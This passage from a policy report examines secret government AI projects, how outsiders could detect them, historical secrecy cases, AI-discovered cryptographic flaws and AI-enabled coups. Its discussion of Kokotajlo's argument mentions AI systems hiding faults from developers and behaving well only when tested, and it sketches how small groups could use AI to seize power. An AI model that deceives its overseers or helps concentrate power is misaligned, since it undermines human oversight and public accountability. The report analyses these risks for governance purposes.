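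The memorandum also directs the intelligence agencies to prioritize collecting information on foreign AI technologies that threaten American interests. It does not mention stealing model weights, but foreign developers have reason to see American agencies as potential thieves too.

### When access becomes concentration

How much an agency's privileged access concentrates power depends on who else has the model, how long the head start lasts, which restrictions apply, and how heavily the agency uses the model.

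| Access | Who else has the model | Head start | Restrictions | Scale of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI tests | The developer | Often before release | Often reduced or removed | Limited by few staff and little compute |
| June testing programme | The developer, later its partners | Up to 30 days over other partners | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| NSA and Mythos Preview | About 40 organisations | Ahead of the public | Unclear | Unclear |
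| Stolen weights | The developer and its customers | Only if stolen before release | Thief can remove many | Limited by the thief's chips |

The government's lead over the public could be longer than thirty days, because that period ends when other trusted partners get the model. If the public got it two months after those partners, the government would have a three-month lead. That may matter little while each model is a modest improvement on the last, but it would matter a great deal if the agency could use the time for automated AI research. None of the reported uses is of that kind.

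Scale can give an agency an advantage even if it gets a model no earlier than anyone else. A bank and the NSA might rent the same model on the same day, but only the NSA could apply it to billions of intercepted messages. At $35,000 per chip, the $800 million reportedly available for urgent purchases would buy enough chips to run about 700 copies of the hypothetical two-trillion-number model. An overseer would need to know how much computing power each agency uses, and on what data, because a public register of which agencies have which models would not reveal this advantage.

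On the public evidence, the NSA did not have exclusive use of a frontier model in 2026. Anthropic and dozens of other organisations also had Mythos. But for two weeks in June, a government order kept Mythos 5 from every user outside Anthropic, including the NSA, and the government then decided which institutions could have it back. If Commerce had exempted the NSA, the agency could have been the only outside user, without building, buying or stealing the model.

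## Could a government keep such a project secret, and from whom?

A government could probably hide a frontier AI project from the public for years, and from most legislators for almost as long. Hiding it from a rival intelligence service would be harder, because such services constantly look for these projects and may need only one informant. The Manhattan Project followed this pattern.

### The Manhattan Project

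The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion at the time and employed roughly 125,000 people at its peak in 1944. Most of them did not know what they were making. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, young women watched dials and adjusted knobs on the machines that separated uranium, and their supervisors would not tell them why.

Congress funded the Manhattan Project without a debate. President Roosevelt first drew on emergency funds, and the War Department later listed the costs under vague headings such as "expediting production". By February 1944 the sums were too large to go unnoticed, so the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, told three leaders of the House of Representatives about the atomic bomb, and then four senators in June. They helped get the funding approved, and most of their colleagues voted for it without knowing its purpose.

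As a senator, Harry Truman led a committee that investigated waste in the war effort, and in June 1943 it began asking about a huge plant at Hanford in Washington State. Secretary of War Henry Stimson asked him to leave the matter alone, and he agreed. A letter Truman wrote the next month shows he had heard that the plant was for a secret weapon that would cause an enormous explosion. Nobody briefed him when he became vice president in January 1945. Stimson mentioned the weapon to him on 12 April, hours after Roosevelt's death, and gave him a full account on 25 April, less than four months before the bombing of Hiroshima.

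| Who | When they learned of the work |
|---|---|
| Soviet intelligence | British research in 1941, detailed reports on the American project from 1944 |
| Three House leaders | February 1944 |
| Four senators | June 1944 |
| Truman | A hint in 1943, a full briefing in April 1945 |
| Most of Congress and the public | August 1945 |

The most important Soviet source was Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist who had fled to Britain. He came to the United States with a British scientific team in December 1943, and the Americans relied on the British to vet him. He met his Soviet courier in New York in February 1944, the month Stimson briefed the House leaders, and moved to the Los Alamos laboratory that August. Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist at Los Alamos, approached Soviet intelligence on his own initiative a few months later.

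*The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the army's counterintelligence chief set up guards and hidden watchers at every site, vetted workers and coordinated with the FBI. These measures worked better on citizens because they did not know what to look for. Newspapers had also agreed not to mention atomic research. In March 1944 the Cleveland Press did write about a secret town in New Mexico, but it could only guess at the town's purpose.

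Soviet intelligence already knew that a bomb might be possible, so it knew which questions to ask. It also kept its discoveries secret, so the spying did not alert the American public. Spying was easier at Los Alamos because the scientists there needed to discuss problems freely, and the strict compartments that kept Oak Ridge workers ignorant would have slowed them down.

Secrecy worked much better against Germany. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) reports that physicists led by Leo Szilard began withholding papers in early 1940, before the government required it. One unpublished result showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got the measurement wrong, turned to heavy water and never obtained enough of it. But the lack of papers also gave the Soviet Union a clue, because in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped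 printing work on nuclear fission and wrote to Stalin about it.

*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* concludes that spying sped up the Soviet bomb only slightly, though even this may have mattered strategically. The American government also gave away a good deal itself. Six days after Hiroshima, it published the Smyth Report, an official history that showed which methods of producing bomb material had worked.

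### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union kept a large weapons programme from its rivals for much longer. In 1972 it signed the treaty banning biological weapons, and about two years later it set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation that made drugs and vaccines. It secretly developed weapons from diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. Its former deputy head, Ken Alibek, said it had about 40 sites and more than 30,000 staff.

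Western governments suspected that the Soviet Union had a secret biological weapons programme, especially after anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The West did not grasp the programme's scale until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. American and British experts visited several sites in January 1991, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. Rival governments therefore lacked a clear picture of the programme for about 15 years, and Soviet citizens for about 18.

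Biopreparat had advantages that the Manhattan Project lacked. It worked in a closed country and employed no foreign scientists like Fuchs. It also made real medicines, often with equipment that could also make biological weapons, so satellite photographs of a fermentation plant could not show what was growing inside. A data centre offers similar cover, because the same chips can train a military model or run a commercial one.

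### How large would a secret project be?

This report's rough calculation starts with a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, slightly larger than the largest that Berg and Ho knew of in mid-2025. The run would last 90 days, or 7.78 million seconds, and use H100-class chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. Each chip would need 1.4 kilowatts, including power for cooling and other equipment.

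- Chips: 5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.78 × 10⁶) ≈ 160,000
- Power: 160,000 × 1.4 kW ≈ 225 megawatts

The figure for power is reasonable. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives about 130 megawatts for 100,000 H100s, or 1.3 kilowatts each, and xAI's Colossus used about 1.5 kilowatts per chip. The assumed speed is about 40% of an H100's maximum for the 16-bit arithmetic commonly used in training. One of Berg and Ho's estimates implies about 1.3 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for each chip, which is above that maximum and would require less precise arithmetic. At that speed the run would need only 50,000 chips and 70 megawatts.

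A patient government could also reduce the footprint by training more slowly:

| Length of run | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 160,000 | 225 MW |
| 180 days | 80,000 | 113 MW |
| 1 year | 40,000 | 56 MW |
| 5.5 years | 7,100 | 10 MW |

A training run that took five and a half years would produce an obsolete model, so a secret project can only shrink so far if it is to stay at the frontier. Newer chips do more work with the same electricity, but the largest training runs have probably grown since mid-2025 too. The calculation also leaves out the experiments before the main run and the chips needed to use the finished model.

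At Colossus's price of about $35,000 per chip, 160,000 chips would cost $5.6 billion. That is about 7% of the national intelligence budget requested for 2027, and less than a twentieth of what the Manhattan Project's peak year would cost today at the same share of GDP. Democracies have hidden spending on this scale from their legislatures. Successive British governments kept Chevaline, an upgrade to the country's nuclear missiles, from Parliament until 1980, by which time its expected cost had reached about £1 billion. An American administration could use rules that let it tell only a few members of Congress about some secret programmes, or it could pay a company for "cloud services" so that the accounts show no obvious chip purchase.

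The project would need far fewer people than the atomic bomb did, since companies already make the chips. Aschenbrenner's plan for a national project had only a few hundred core researchers. At Los Alamos, Soviet intelligence had at least four informants among a few thousand staff, or roughly one in a thousand. If each member of a 300-person AI team independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing on secrets each year, the chance that at least one would do so would be 26% within a year and 59% within three years. The real rate could be very different, but a smaller team clearly makes secrecy easier. Automated AI research would make the team smaller still.

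### What could outsiders see?

Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, and the equipment that removes it is often the most visible part of a data centre. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) worked out how this evidence weakens as a site gets smaller. They assume that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts. A site of that size usually has rows of cooling towers or large water chillers around a building of only about 2,000 square metres. It would stand out in the United States, where just 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower.

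With 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment resembles what a hospital or supermarket has on its roof. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) recommends using infrared imaging to detect heat from concealed data centres. A government could build one underground, but it would still have to get rid of the heat and the excavated earth. Radar satellites can reveal tiny changes between images of the same place, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's account of nuclear monitoring. So they might detect digging at a camouflaged site, but not what the tunnels were for.

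The electricity company would also probably notice a site that draws 225 megawatts from the public grid. The state could instead generate its own power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts of electricity. Generating power this way would hide the site from anyone studying the grid, but analysts could look for the power plant in satellite images.

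Public records help outsiders study large data centers in open countries. Epoch AI estimated the capacity of xAI's Colossus 2 from land-use maps, permits for gas turbines and pictures of cooling equipment, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. A government might file no public permits for a secret military site, and outsiders would have fewer such records for a site in China.

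Chip sales can also be traced. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming owners, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown buyers. A run with 160,000 chips would need about a seventh of the chips attributed to China. However, knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is, and the data centres Epoch AI had identified held only 15% of the chips.

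Another clue is researchers disappearing from public life, as American physicists did in 1942. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests interviewing researchers and people close to them, searching financial records for unusual hiring or chip rentals, and making fake job offers to find people willing to join an illegal project. Intelligence agencies have used methods similar to some of these against secret weapons programmes, but they have also raised false alarms. In 2002 and 2003, American and British agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq still had chemical and biological weapons.

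Human sources may become more useful as technical evidence becomes easier to collect and to fake. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article on the CIA's website, argues that AI will make technical collection cheap while flooding analysts with noise and disinformation. Vladimir Pasechnik, a Soviet bioweapons scientist who defected in 1989, could explain what went on inside a building that satellites had only photographed. A government that learned about an AI project from a similar source might keep the information secret to protect the informant, so its own citizens could find out much later.

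### The chances of detection

Published estimates mostly concern how much computing power a state could hide, not how likely a particular project is to be discovered. Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory combined evidence on building design, electricity use and chip ownership. They think outsiders can still find most sites of 10,000 H100s or more if the owner doesn't try to hide them. They can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if the owner does try, although they say the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

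The 10-megawatt threshold for satellite detection rests on a single test by the AI researcher Joshua Clymer. His image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample but missed all four smaller ones. An intelligence agency with sharper images and other sources might do better, but a state that disguised its data centres might defeat a classifier tested on undisguised ones.

By this estimate, a new site with the 160,000 chips needed for a 90-day training run would be larger than the hidden sites that Koopmanschap and Barten consider plausible. A site with 40,000 chips would fall within their range and could finish the run in a year. A government might therefore be able to avoid notice by training more slowly.

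The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled how much compute China could divert before an agreement with the United States if it began preparing a year ahead. The analysis is in a supplement to the group's 2026 scenario *AI 2040*. A passage quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A* estimates that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% interval) without the United States obtaining unambiguous evidence. The median was equivalent to about 1.5 million H100s, more than nine times what the 90-day run needs.

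According to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the supplement estimated that investigators could locate about 98.5% of existing chips, mostly because large sites are visible and manufacturers keep customer records. It also estimated that the hidden remainder would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion and a decisive strategic advantage. The second estimate assumes an agreement that also limits how quickly better training methods reach the secret project, so it offers little reassurance today.

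These forecasts depend heavily on the authors' judgement, and members of the forecasting group disagreed about covert projects while writing the scenario. The forecasts also assume that the United States carries out its monitoring plan well. Without an agreement, a government would not have to declare its chips, and inspectors would have no right to visit. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) finds that an agreement lasts only while each country still has time to respond to a secret advance.

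### A secret project inside a known data centre

Finding a building does not reveal what its computers are doing. In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Webster speculates that a huge military complex under construction near Beijing could hide a data centre for AGI. He says he found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, but that a government running such a programme would try to conceal the evidence. By that reasoning, almost any large secret building could house an AGI project, and this complex may well be just a command centre.

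A company's data centre would hide the project better than a military base because people already expect companies to train AI there. The 160,000 chips in the example are about 1% of the 15.7 million with known owners, and training on them would use less than a quarter of the power at a one-gigawatt site. The project would need no new building, and the company would have no unusual chip order to explain.

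*Verification methods for international AI agreements* proposes that outsiders might estimate how much computation took place from the electricity used. But they could not tell from this who ordered the work or what data went into it. According to 404 Media, Epoch AI acknowledges that even perfect analysis of a data centre may not reveal who is using it.

The company could tell most of its staff that the machines were being used for an ordinary commercial model. A small group would still have to know the truth, including the researchers who designed the run and probably some of the people who allocated the chips. To discover the project, an outsider would need one of these people to talk, or a copy of the records showing which work ran on which machines.

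Rival states could try to obtain those records by hacking. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes an attack on a leading American company's AI data centre in which intruders stole intellectual property. The account comes from the investigation behind *America's Superintelligence Project*, which also warns that American data centres depend on Chinese manufacturers for important components. If a rival state's hackers found a secret training run, their government could know about it while legislators in the country running it did not.

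Better security could close that gap, but would make the project harder to hide. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* predicts that an AI Manhattan Project would need its own servers with no outside connection and stricter protection than most secure government facilities, which already have thick walls, armed guards and a ban on phones. A company could isolate part of an existing data centre, but its other employees would notice the guards. A separate site would keep those employees away, but satellite images could reveal the new building.

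## What happens to the balance of power while a capability is undisclosed?

The holder of a secret capability can use it while everyone else plans as if it didn't exist. Neither legislators nor targets have reason to act, so the capability goes unregulated and undefended against. Whether this gives the holder lasting power depends largely on how soon someone else makes the same discovery. Some of the best evidence comes from cryptography, where intelligence agencies kept important discoveries secret for decades. In late 2026, AI companies also told the US government about weaknesses in encryption before they told the public.

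### Kokotajlo's case against secret training

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (April 2025) that secrecy would make people more likely to lose control of an AI system, and would also put too much power in a few hands. His argument has five premises:

1. There is a good chance that someone will train AGI before 2030.
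2. Its developer will keep it secret for at least some months. Kokotajlo guessed that three to nine months already passed between a new capability's existence and its announcement. He expected leaders to want longer, for fear of a public backlash, faster competitors or a shutdown.
3. They will probably be able to keep the secret, because companies are improving their internal security and automated AI research needs fewer people.
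4. They will tell the White House. A president who first heard of the project from a whistleblower might close it, but one who already knew would see the whistleblower as a traitor.
5. Only a few dozen people will then check whether the AI is trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials will decide which warnings to take seriously.

The danger of losing control comes from faults that an AI system tries to hide from its developers. If the system is more capable than its developers and has wide permissions, one such fault could be catastrophic. Kokotajlo expects hurried, largely automated development to produce at least a few. He points out that SpaceX's rockets still blow up, even though its engineers have detailed simulations based on well-understood physics. AI developers have no comparable laws for predicting what goals a neural network will learn. He therefore thinks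 the small group will most likely trust a system it shouldn't.

If the system does obey them, the same few people have unprecedented power. They could try to take over the government. Kokotajlo also describes a more ordinary temptation for leaders who had made reckless decisions. They might fear a trial if they gave up power, and ask their AI how to avoid one.

The second premise looks less certain for companies than for state agencies. The public knew about Anthropic's Mythos Preview, for example, even though it couldn't use the model. Companies want customers and investors to know what they have built. An intelligence agency has no customers or investors, and announcing a hacking tool would reduce the tool's value.

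Kokotajlo's safety argument also assumes that outsiders would find faults that a few dozen insiders miss. He estimates that openness would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the problem. The extra brainpower should help with faults that show up in testing, but it would help less with a system that behaves well whenever it is tested.

### What openness spreads and what it speeds up

Kokotajlo used to think openness was harmful because it would intensify a race that the least careful developer might win. He changed his mind after concluding that rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway, and that the Chinese government would find out even if the American public didn't.

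Bostrom examined his earlier worry in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), considering openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals separately. Sharing code and science spreads the ability to build AI, which makes a monopoly less likely. It also speeds up development, because nobody has to rediscover what others already know, and it shrinks the leader's lead. A developer that is a year ahead can spend three months on safety tests and stay ahead, but one that is two weeks ahead probably can't. Bostrom feared that openness about code, science and possibly capabilities could create a race that nobody could win without skipping safety work. He thought openness about safety techniques and goals was plausibly good in all respects.

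Kokotajlo's proposals aim to allow scrutiny without spreading the technology. Once a system passed a set score on certain tests, its developer would publish the results of its best internal models and a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe. Staff would be allowed to criticise the safety case in public. At least 10,000 outside researchers would be able to query the internal models under close monitoring, without access to the weights. Kokotajlo is less confident of these measures than of his case against secrecy.

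Commenters on *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* disagreed about how much disclosure would help competitors. One said that American companies don't spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project, so competitors would learn a lot from disclosure. It would point them to the right research, help them raise money and let them distil the models. Another replied that people in the industry and their investors basically know what is happening already, while everyone else can dismiss it as hype because they lack credible evidence. The first commenter came to agree that transparency would probably increase spending on safety, but saw a 2% to 20% chance that public pressure would reduce it.

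The objector also noted that if only the careful companies are open, the reckless ones gain information from them. That is a good reason to apply any disclosure rule to every developer.

A legislature has to know about a project to stop it, which it can sometimes do by cutting off money or changing the law. But openness has a real limit. Whoever chooses the goals of a superintelligent system holds the power, whether that is a company's leaders or the president, and humanity has no reliable way to make the choice together. For this reason, another reader doubted that disclosure would redistribute power at all.

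### How far behind would outsiders be?

The following simple model is only an illustration of how quickly outsiders could lose track of undisclosed progress. Suppose capability doubles every T months and outsiders see only what existed L months ago. They then underestimate the current system by a factor of 2^(L/T). If T is four months, that factor is about 2.8 for a lag of six months, 8 for 12 months and 64 for 24 months.

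These factors overstate the holder's advantage over its rivals, because the rivals keep working in the meantime. The holder's exclusivity ends when it discloses the capability or a rival catches up, so it lasts for the shorter of L, the number of months until disclosure, and C, the number of months a rival needs to catch up.

| Disclosure lag | Public underestimates capability by | Exclusivity if a rival needs 4 months | Exclusivity if a rival needs 12 months |
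|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 4 months | 6 months |
| 12 months | 8 times | 4 months | 12 months |
| 24 months | 64 times | 4 months | 12 months |

If capability doubles every four months, an agency that hid its work for two years could be 64 times as capable as the public believed, but only twice as capable as a rival four months behind it. It would be eight times as capable as a rival 12 months behind.

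Epoch AI estimates that the best models with public weights trail the best closed ones by about four months. This is only a rough guide to C, because it measures the time between public releases. If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, open models would match the capability about seven months after it first existed. Closed competitors may match it sooner.

Secrecy could also lengthen the time rivals need to catch up. On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA warned that Chinese companies were distilling American frontier models on an industrial scale. Rivals couldn't distil a secret model because they couldn't query it. They would also have no published methods to copy and might not know that a particular approach works. If the holder used its system to automate AI research, the gap could keep growing.

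Restricting access to a publicly known model seems to delay competitors less than keeping the model secret. In June 2026 the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, said they expected the hacking abilities of restricted frontier models to be widely available within the year, CyberScoop reported. Their developers had announced those models, so competitors knew what to aim for.

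The model has other weaknesses. A system that can do tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as useful to a spy. A rival that catches up may also keep its capability secret. Two agencies could then have the same capability, each wrongly believing it was the only one, without the public knowing about either.

### Two secrets from the 1970s

GCHQ's discovery of public-key cryptography fits the model well. Clifford Cocks of GCHQ devised the method now called RSA in 1973, and the agency kept his work secret for 24 years. But GCHQ had the method to itself for only four of those years, because academics at MIT published it in 1977. For the next 20 years, GCHQ was mainly concealing that it had been first.

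Even during those four years, the discovery gave GCHQ little power. Armies would have valued an easier way to set up secure communications, but computers were too slow to use the method in the field. GCHQ told the NSA about it, and neither agency is known to have used it much at the time. The method became important when millions of people began shopping and banking online, which required the public to have it too.

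Differential cryptanalysis is a way of attacking ciphers. An attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how the encrypted versions differ, which can reveal the key. IBM researchers found the technique in 1974 while designing the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), and learned that the NSA already knew of it. IBM kept it secret at the NSA's request. The Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the technique around 1990, and IBM confirmed in 1994 that it had known. The technique stayed secret for about 16 years after IBM found it because very few people outside government worked on such problems.

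IBM chose the internal tables of its DES cipher to resist differential cryptanalysis, an attack that was then secret. Because IBM couldn't explain the choice, critics suspected for years that the NSA had hidden a back door in the tables. The NSA also knew of the attack, which could work against other countries' ciphers if their designers didn't know about it. Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, later wrote that publishing it would have weakened the American advantage in cryptography. The NSA still hasn't disclosed how many foreign messages it read this way.

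The NSA may have gained more power over DES from a weakness that everyone could see, its short key. The agency persuaded IBM to accept a 56-bit key, so short that a large enough computer could try every possibility. In 1977 the American cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated that a $20 million machine could find a key in about a day. Hardly anyone but a large intelligence agency could afford one. By 1998 a campaign group had built a machine that broke DES in under three days for less than $250,000.

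### The discoveries announced in December 2026

The first public hints were rumours. On 25 November 2026, according to thezvi's timeline in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that AI companies were almost certainly withholding cryptographic "bombshells". Four days later Charles Hoskinson, founder of the cryptocurrency Cardano, said he had been briefed on an Anthropic paper and posted its scrambled title, which someone had unscrambled by the next morning.

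That evening, 30 November, Anthropic released four papers on lattice problems, the mathematical puzzles that protect some "post-quantum" encryption, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Unreleased Claude models had found a quantum method that solves some of these problems faster in theory, but only for keys much larger than anyone uses. Existing methods are still far quicker for real keys. Anthropic had shown drafts to the US government and outside cryptographers, more than 20 of whom formed a review group that weekend. The group found that the attack falls far short of breaking current standards.

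The NSA issued a more serious warning on 2 December, saying AI companies had disclosed discoveries "that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". It told operators of the most sensitive military and intelligence networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption. In a separate statement, the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office judged that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, endorsed the government's advice later that day (Chan, 2026, *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*).

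In a joint statement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) confirmed that they had separately found the weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. They said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when, but would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that the government and the companies had coordinated their statements to calm the public.

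The official statements leave out most of what outsiders would need to judge the danger. Press reports and experts have filled some of the gaps:

| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| AI companies found weaknesses in cryptography now in use | NSA, later OpenAI and Anthropic |
| The threat is not immediate and widespread | NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office |
| The weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers | An unnamed US official, later OpenAI and Anthropic |
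| The weaknesses don't affect the new post-quantum standards | OpenAI and Anthropic |
| People should assume that RSA and elliptic-curve systems are vulnerable | Cloudflare's chief executive |
| AI has broken RSA | Online rumour, without confirmation |

The unnamed official spoke to the Wall Street Journal, whose story Hindustan Times ran as *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. Matthew Prince, chief executive of Cloudflare, which handles a large share of web traffic, said the company had received a briefing but could not give details. Cybernews' *No longer a drill* reports his advice on RSA and elliptic curves, the two most common kinds of public-key encryption. It also quotes the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who called the idea that common elliptic curves are broken a mere hypothesis.

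RSA or elliptic curves are still the most likely candidates. The companies recommend the new standards because they rely on different mathematics, and thezvi reports that Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December that they would move away from P-256, a widely used elliptic curve. The NSA's guidance is harder to interpret. The agency tells operators to remove several methods that protect websites, software and cryptocurrencies, but the government had never approved those methods for its most sensitive systems. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the guidance doesn't describe any of them as broken and allows RSA with longer keys as a stopgap. This suggests the NSA doesn't believe the companies have found a practical way to break RSA at every key length.

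### Who gained from the delay?

Delaying publication had a good defensive purpose. If the companies had published their methods at once, criminals and foreign agencies could have begun using them in attacks before anyone had upgraded. Nolan (2026) reported in *‘This isn’t over’* that Prince said, the day before the NSA's warning, that such results would have to be "very carefully shared with critical parties" first.

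Replacing encryption takes much longer than patching an ordinary software flaw, because some of it sits in equipment that owners can't update. An executive order of June 2026 gave US agencies until 2035 to finish replacing theirs, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. Staying silent until everyone was safe would have meant almost a decade of secrecy. Instead, the government announced that the weaknesses existed and recommended a remedy, while the companies withheld the methods. This was a sensible compromise, since people need to adopt the new standards whatever the details turn out to be.

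Partial disclosure caused problems of its own. Bitcoin fell by as much as 14% on 3 December, to its lowest level in more than two years, although no official had said that anyone could break its encryption. Cloudflare's shares rose by 15% the same day, according to Landymore (2026), in *The CEO of Cloudflare Is “Vagueposting About the End of the Internet*. Anyone who knew about the warning in advance could have made a lot of money, though there is no public evidence that anyone did.

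Early knowledge also gave some organisations more time to protect themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish upgrading in the first half of 2027, and Cloudflare brought its target forward from 2029 to 2027. According to IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Ignore This'* (2026), the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to complete their most urgent upgrades by 2031. Most companies and foreign governments apparently began preparing only after the public warning.

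The NSA could gain the most, because it both breaks foreign encryption and protects American networks. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* explains that intelligence agencies in the United States and elsewhere store huge amounts of encrypted data, hoping to read it later. If a weakness makes old messages readable, upgrading encryption in 2027 won't protect those an agency copied in 2020. Disclosure would therefore make the secret less useful against future messages, but not against stored ones.

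There is no public evidence that the NSA has used the discoveries in this way, or that they are practical enough to use. The agency urged people to move to stronger encryption, which would be an odd choice if it mainly wanted to exploit the weaknesses for years. It may also have expected others to find them. Two companies had already found them separately, apparently within a fairly short time, and both warned that laboratories outside the United States were also doing this research. IBM and the NSA had differential cryptanalysis to themselves for 16 years, which would be hard to repeat.

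The elliptic-curve rumours will probably fade once someone publishes the mathematics. The question of how long the NSA knew may persist, because the companies are withholding the dates. Without those dates, outsiders can't calculate how long disclosure was delayed or tell how much of the delay resulted from the government's advice. The delay could be a few weeks or most of a year.

Some mathematicians blamed the secrecy for the panic. Elliot Glazer complained that the lattice paper's results were harmless in practice, so keeping it quiet for weeks had caused needless alarm. thezvi replied that critics had wrongly assumed nothing else was going on. Both have a point, because the harmless paper and the serious discoveries called for different treatment, and outsiders couldn't tell them apart. The cryptographers' review group asked AI companies to report which systems they had attacked, which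 had resisted and how much effort they had spent. Regular reports of this kind would give outsiders better information than rumours without revealing how to carry out the attacks.

### How governments decide whether to reveal a flaw

For flaws that it discovers or buys, the US government has a formal procedure called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Officials use it to decide whether to tell the manufacturer, so that it can fix the flaw, or to keep the flaw for spying, policing or military operations. The White House published the current rules in 2017:

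1. An agency that learns of a flaw unknown to the public submits it with a recommendation to a secretariat, which the NSA runs.
2. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one working day, and they have five working days to respond.
3. If they disagree with the recommendation, they have seven working days to discuss it.
4. A review board then decides, by majority vote if necessary. Its members include the CIA and the departments of defence, commerce, state and the treasury.
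5. An agency that objects to the decision can take it to the National Security Council.

The board weighs the flaw's value for intelligence and other operations against how many people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do and how likely others are to find the same flaw. If it decides to disclose the flaw, the manufacturer should normally hear within seven working days. If it decides against disclosure, it reconsiders the flaw every year.

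An agency that keeps a software flaw secret can lose control of the tool it uses to exploit the flaw. The NSA reportedly exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years with a hacking tool called EternalBlue, and told Microsoft about the flaw only after learning that someone had stolen the tool. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, and hackers published the tool in April. In May the WannaCry attack, which the American and British governments blamed on North Korea, used the tool to disable computers around the world, including many in British hospitals that had not installed the fix.

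It isn't public whether officials put the December discoveries through this process. The rules make the NSA responsible for submitting flaws in cryptography it has approved, but they allow agreements with private companies to restrict what the government may disclose. OpenAI and Anthropic funded the discoveries themselves, so they could probably have published without permission. But they depend on the government for contracts and favourable rules, which gave them a reason to follow its advice.

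Britain leaves more of the decision to its intelligence service, GCHQ, which runs its own process with a presumption in favour of disclosure, though a judicial commissioner's office outside the agency reviews how it works. China requires companies to report flaws in their network products to the industry ministry within 48 hours, and generally forbids them to publish details before a fix is available. In 2023 researchers at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, found that the industry ministry shares these reports with bodies linked to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service.

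The American process handles flaws one at a time, which may not work if an agency has a model that finds many. In 2023 the government disclosed 39 flaws through the process, including ten it had reviewed in earlier years, and did not publish how many it kept secret. If a model found a thousand a year, the board would have to review about four every working day. It would probably have to let the agency running the model sort them first, and that agency would often be the one that wanted to keep them secret.

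## Could one agency use such a lead to take or keep power at home?

Even with the most capable AI, an intelligence agency would find it hard to seize power in a democracy on its own, because it has few armed staff and no public claim to rule. It could more easily help a sitting president or prime minister weaken opponents and stay in office. In both cases, the danger is that AI could do work that now depends on people who might refuse.

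### Why rulers need other people

A ruler needs soldiers to carry out orders, officials to run the ministries, and workers to keep the economy going. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that this dependence spreads power through society, even under dictators, and that advanced AI could end the dependence.

Leaders who try to seize power have had to rely on people who can refuse, and in South Korea in 2024 some did. On the night of 3 December, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Hong Jang-won, a deputy director of the National Intelligence Service, later testified that Yoon phoned and told him to help round up politicians. Hong did not do it. Many of the soldiers at parliament held back, and 190 legislators got inside and voted against martial law. Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it.

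A small conspiracy is easier to hide than a large one. Suppose an illegal plan needs 500 people, and each independently has a 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. If AI cuts the number of people needed to ten, that chance rises to about 90%. Real conspirators watch each other and don't decide independently, so these figures only illustrate the direction of the effect.

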